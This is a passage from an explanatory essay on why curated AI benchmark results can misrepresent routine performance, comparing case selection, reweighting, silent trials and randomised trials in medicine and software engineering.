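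**Poor questions and ignored advice.** People may leave out important facts or reject a correct answer, as in the Oxford trial of chatbots with the public. Researchers can detect this by giving the AI the full details of the same cases without a user. On the six unreleased cases, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors who used it, and case selection can't explain the difference because the cases were identical. Conversation logs can then show which problem occurred. If the right answer never appeared on the screen, the problem was the question or the model. If it did appear, the user missed or rejected it. Vague requests are harder to classify because they are part of routine work, so a benchmark that rewrites them to be clear introduces an editing error.

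**Different measures of success.** A benchmark may count correct diagnoses while a clinic counts recoveries. Researchers can detect this by scoring the same answers by both standards, as METR did when maintainers reviewed code that had passed the tests. In a study of 20 teaching cases by Brodeur and colleagues, o1-preview's lead over physicians depended on the measure. On a scale for well-documented reasoning, o1-preview earned full marks for 78 of 80 responses, compared with 28 of 80 for experienced physicians. But it did not consider significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses at the start than the physicians did.

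**Set-ups that under-use the model.** A simple prompt or a small computing budget can hide what a model can do. MAI-DxO's simulated panel raised the accuracy of ordinary models by 11 points on average. If only the benchmark uses an elaborate set-up like this, the field result will look worse for reasons unrelated to the cases. Running both set-ups on both kinds of case would show whether this had happened. *SWE-rebench* reports a partial example. With five attempts at each task instead of one, DeepSeek-V3-0324 solved 57.4 percent of the Verified tasks and 32.4 percent of the newer tasks at least once. The extra attempts helped on both, but the gap grew from 18 to 25 points, so too few attempts can't have caused it.

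## Test designs that measure routine performance

Many of these explanations would be easier to rule out if benchmarks drew their cases from routine work, but few do. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-technology conferences and recorded how their creators had chosen the cases. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

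| How the creators chose cases | Used it at all | Used nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: defined a range of tasks and picked from it deliberately | 55% | 18% |
| Criterion: kept whatever passed set rules | 46% | 11% |
| Convenience: took data that was easy to get | 39% | 12% |
| Random: drew cases by chance from a defined range | 17% | 7% |

Random selection helps only if the pool of cases includes routine ones, since a random sample of exam questions contains only exam questions. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score doesn't predict how it would handle larger numbers.

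Researchers who want to know about routine performance have several better options, which differ greatly in cost.

### Counting the cases left out

The easiest step is to publish a flow chart showing how many candidate cases there were and how many each filter removed. Bean and colleagues did this for their review. They started with 46,114 articles. A keyword search left 2,189, screening by an AI model left 522, and human reviewers kept 445.

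A flow chart shows where cases disappeared, but not whether losing them changed the score. To find that out, researchers can compare the cases they kept with those they dropped, as Kim and colleagues did when they cut 1,229 software tasks to 381 for RealSWE. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 53.9 percent of the kept tasks and 63.0 percent of the others, so its score on the whole pool would have been:

(381 × 53.9 + 848 × 63.0) / 1,229 = 60.2 percent

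The selection therefore lowered this model's score by about 6 points. This drop is the case-mix error in the covariance formula, and it can be calculated directly here because the model attempted every task in the pool. The kept tasks also needed larger changes, averaging 134 lines compared with 94.

The comparison covers only the 1,229 tasks in the pool, all of which had already passed the filters of two earlier benchmarks. Most bugs that fail those filters have no test for scoring a model.

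The order in which filters are applied can change which tasks end up in a benchmark. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta builds Harvest, a private benchmark, from its developers' requests to a coding assistant. When the team ran the candidate tests first and then checked whether they were relevant, 108 tasks remained. Checking relevance first left 132, including tasks in three programming languages (Kotlin, Swift and TypeScript) that the other order had eliminated. In a check small enough for any benchmark builder to do, the team also examined 50 requests that an AI classifier had rejected as untestable, and judged that 10 of them could have been tested.

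### Adding cases with nothing to find

A test can include healthy patients, working code and questions that have no answer. The tester then reports the share of real problems the AI finds and the share of problem-free cases in which it raises a false alarm.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) mentions a small test of this kind, called "eager editing", which asks a coding agent questions that call for no change to the code. Such requests are common. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings of real coding sessions and found that 18 percent of requests asked the agent to explain existing code or behaviour, and 12 percent asked for new code.

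The scoring rule has to change as well. More than 80 percent of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review relied at least partly on exact matching, which usually gives zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". An AI loses nothing by guessing under that rule. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. An AI whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect to gain:

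p − c × (1 − p)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and declining to answer scores 0. If the AI has probability p of being correct, its expected score from answering is positive only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of 4 points, the AI should answer only when it is more than 80 percent sure. The penalty should depend on the harm a false alarm does, so it would be higher for one that leads to an unnecessary biopsy than for one that leads to an unnecessary blood test.

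Testers need many problem-free cases to measure rare false alarms. An AI that raises a false alarm in 1 percent of such cases has about a 5 percent chance of raising none in 300 (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent, a tester therefore needs to see no false alarms in about 300 problem-free cases.

It can also be hard to prove that a case is problem-free. A patient who seems healthy may become ill next month, and the AI systems in DARPA's security competition found real flaws in code where the organisers had planted none. Testers also have to decide how many problem-free cases to include. If half the patients in a test are healthy but 95 percent of the clinic's patients are healthy, the overall score will still be misleading.

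### Reweighting to the routine case mix

Testers can correct the proportions afterwards by giving each kind of case a weight:

weight = share of routine cases / share of test cases

Evaluators multiply each result by its weight, add up the products and divide by the number of test cases. Kinds of case that are more common in the test than in routine work then count for less, and those that are less common count for more.

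Suppose the invented hospital from earlier has 10,000 patients, with the same proportions of plain, ambiguous and rare cases. A journal publishes 10 percent of the rare cases and 1 percent of the others, which makes a test of 190 cases.

| Kind of case | Share of patients | Cases in the test | Weight | AI | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 60 | 1.9 | 90% | 92% |
| Ambiguous | 30% | 30 | 1.9 | 40% | 45% |
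| Rare | 10% | 100 | 0.19 | 80% | 20% |

The AI gets 54 plain, 12 ambiguous and 80 rare cases right, or 146 out of 190 (77 percent). Its reweighted score is:

(54 × 1.9 + 12 × 1.9 + 80 × 0.19) / 190 = 0.74

After reweighting, the AI scores about 74 percent, which is its true success rate in the hospital. The doctor's score rises from 47 to 71 percent, and the AI's lead falls from 30 points to its true value of about 3.

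The same calculation works on Kim and colleagues' figures. Given the original descriptions of their 381 tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 59.4 percent of the bugs and 48.3 percent of the feature requests. Its weighted score would be 57.9 percent with the mix in SWE-bench Verified, which is 86 percent bugs, and 54.9 percent with the mix of real requests, which is 59 percent bugs. The correction is only 3 points, but it requires no further testing.

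Reweighting makes a score less precise because a few heavily weighted cases dominate it. In the hospital example, the 190 weighted cases give about the same precision as 110 unweighted ones. The method also depends on correct labels. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports that the model used to label its questions by subject was right 87 percent of the time. Reweighting also assumes that the published plain cases resemble the unpublished ones, but editing alone could make them differ.

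Reweighting test results to match routine practice fails for kinds of case that never appear in the test. If plain cases make up 60 percent of routine patients but the journal publishes only rare cases, the weight for plain cases is 60 percent divided by zero, which is undefined. If rare cases make up a tenth of patients and the AI gets 80 percent of them right, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 8 to 98 percent, because the test doesn't measure its performance on the other nine-tenths.

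The public coding benchmark SWE-bench contains only Python, while the most common language in Harvest is Hack, which Meta developed for its own use. Reweighting the Python tasks can't show how well a model writes Hack. Diddee and colleagues' search tool can reveal such gaps in advance, but filling them requires new cases.

### Sampling from logs and records

Those new cases can come from the records of ordinary work. The tester fixes a period and takes every case in it, or a random sample, including the inconvenient ones. The Boston emergency-room study did this with patients. In software, the cases come from logs of what developers typed to their coding agents and what happened next.

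SWE-chat is the largest public collection of sessions, with almost 18,000 from more than 700 projects as of September 2026. *SWE-Together* (2026) turns openly released sessions, including some from SWE-chat, into tasks in which a simulated user replies to the agent. Cursor builds its private benchmark, CursorBench, from its own engineers' sessions. Harvest uses Meta developers' requests word for word.

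These sources still leave out some routine work. SWE-chat includes only developers who chose to install a particular logging tool, and 16 percent of its sessions come from the company that makes the tool. Harvest narrowed tens of thousands of code changes to 132 tasks. Each task had to come from a single request that led to an accepted, testable change, but most sessions in SWE-chat involved several exchanges.

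All three are also unlikely to include requests that the agent handled so badly that the developer gave up, much as case conferences seldom include undiagnosed patients. SWE-chat's tool doesn't save a session if the user abandons the agent's work entirely. Harvest requires a change that Meta merged into its code. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* explains that Cursor finds its tasks by tracing committed code back to the request that produced it.

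Baumann and colleagues estimated how much unrecorded, abandoned sessions could lower the average score. An AI model rated the recorded sessions for success, giving them an average of 73 out of 100. If unrecorded sessions made up 10 percent of all sessions and each deserved a zero, the overall average would be 66. If they made up 30 percent, it would be 51. Nobody knows the real share, but publishing this range is more honest than publishing 73 alone.

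Benchmarks built from real logs can also represent routine work differently. The median CursorBench task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 39 for the median Harvest task. Part of this difference is deliberate, because Cursor makes each new version harder, partly to keep models from reaching the top score. The third version of CursorBench involves more than twice as many lines and files as the first. The harder tasks keep the benchmark useful for comparing strong models but make it less representative of routine work.

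CursorBench is private, so outsiders have to trust Cursor's choice of tasks, and Cursor uses it to test a model that it sells. That model, Composer 2, scored 3 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on CursorBench but 2 points lower on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public benchmark. Cursor trained Composer 2 on tasks chosen to resemble real Cursor sessions, so it may be better at such tasks, but readers can't rule out that the choice of benchmark tasks favoured it.

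Baumann and colleagues could use software to strip names, email addresses and passwords from sessions that developers had already made public. Privacy is harder to protect in medicine, because a patient's history can identify them even without a name. One solution is to run openly downloadable models on hospital records without sending any data outside, as researchers did in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026). This protects patients' privacy, but it excludes models that companies run only on their own servers.

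Routine records often lack a reference answer too. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* describes a study that produced reference answers on site at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after reading an AI's comments. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and judged the plans without knowing which were written with AI assistance. Laboratory tests checked for common conditions. This design provides a reference answer even for unremarkable patients, but it requires a second consultation.

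### Running the system silently

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the AI receives cases as they arrive, but the staff don't see its output. Researchers later compare the output with what happened to the patients. The case mix matches that of routine work as long as the system receives every case, and the AI can't have seen the outcomes because they haven't happened yet.

*The silent trial* shows how much a retrospective test can miss. The researchers had built a model to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had a blocked one. They measured it by AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen infant with a blockage a higher score than one without. The AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, when they ran the model on live patients in real time. They found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and that the image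 format had changed. After they corrected for these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of live patients. Selection was only part of the problem, because the change in image format affected the model's input and not the case mix.

Silent trials are fairly easy to approve because they don't affect anyone's care. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that British hospitals could treat a silent test of an X-ray system as a service evaluation. Even so, *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found that silent trials had received less attention than algorithm development or formal clinical studies. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* adds that researchers use different terms for these trials and have no formal guidance on them.

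In a silent trial, if the AI flags a disease that the doctors don't suspect, they may never order the test that would confirm it or rule it out. The researchers then can't tell a false alarm from a diagnosis that the doctors missed. A silent AI also can't question the patient or order a scan, so the trial doesn't test the skills that were weakest in the simulated consultations. The trial also can't show whether staff would follow good advice. Jha and colleagues add that in software, results from shadow mode are hard to reproduce because both the model's output and the surrounding code keep changing.

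### Randomising everyone who comes

A randomised trial with few exclusions tests the AI and the people who use it together, on the routine mix of cases. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or in the standard way, by two radiologists. Gommers and colleagues reported the results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the standard group, and the AI group had no more false alarms.

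Nearly all the women in the trial were healthy, so it could measure false alarms, which a set of cancer cases would not reveal. Follow-up provided the diagnoses that were not yet known at screening. Researchers usually count a cancer diagnosed between screenings, called an interval cancer, as one that screening missed.

Interval cancers were 12 percent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. AI-supported screening found about 29 percent more cancers, assuming the two groups were the same size. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm, and finding those would raise the detection rate without helping the women who had them. The fall in interval cancers is therefore better evidence of a benefit, though it is not yet conclusive. The trial is still much stronger evidence about ordinary screening than any score on selected images.

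Such trials are slow and expensive, and each tests one version of a system in one health service. Basu (2026) notes that most clinical evaluations of language models still use simulations and that evidence from live care is scarce. A sensible developer would run a trial only after cheaper tests give good reason to expect a benefit.

### When a curated set is the right tool

Curated sets are cheaper than a routine sample and, for some purposes, better. Jha and colleagues write that comparing two coding agents on live users takes weeks and may give some users a worse tool, whereas a fixed benchmark is fast and anyone who has it can repeat the test. A large curated set can also detect smaller differences than a small realistic one. On Harvest's 132 tasks, for example, the three best models scored within about a percentage point of each other, less than the variation between repeated runs.

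A ranking from a curated set of cases is reliable mainly when the gaps between scores are large or the cases resemble the intended use. Cursor notes that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 score less than 2 points apart on SWE-bench Verified, although broader tests separate them more clearly.

Curated cases also usually come with confirmed answers, which makes scoring straightforward. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) calls benchmarks necessary but not sufficient for predicting how a model will perform in health care. A hospital can reasonably reject a model that fails on clear, complete cases before spending money on a silent trial.

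Curated sets are most useful for finding out what an AI could do at its best. A government worried about cyberattacks needs to know whether a model can ever break into a well-defended system, and the model's average success on ordinary office networks is weak evidence of that. Routine samples are inefficient for this purpose. If one target in 100 is hard enough to be informative, a random sample of 500 will contain about five, while a curated set can contain only such targets. Testers can also give the model many attempts and a large computing budget, because they want its best result rather than its typical one.

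If a model succeeds in such a test, that shows it can do the task under those conditions. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may have other ways to succeed. GPT-5, for example, found another way on the university's network despite its middling Cybench score.
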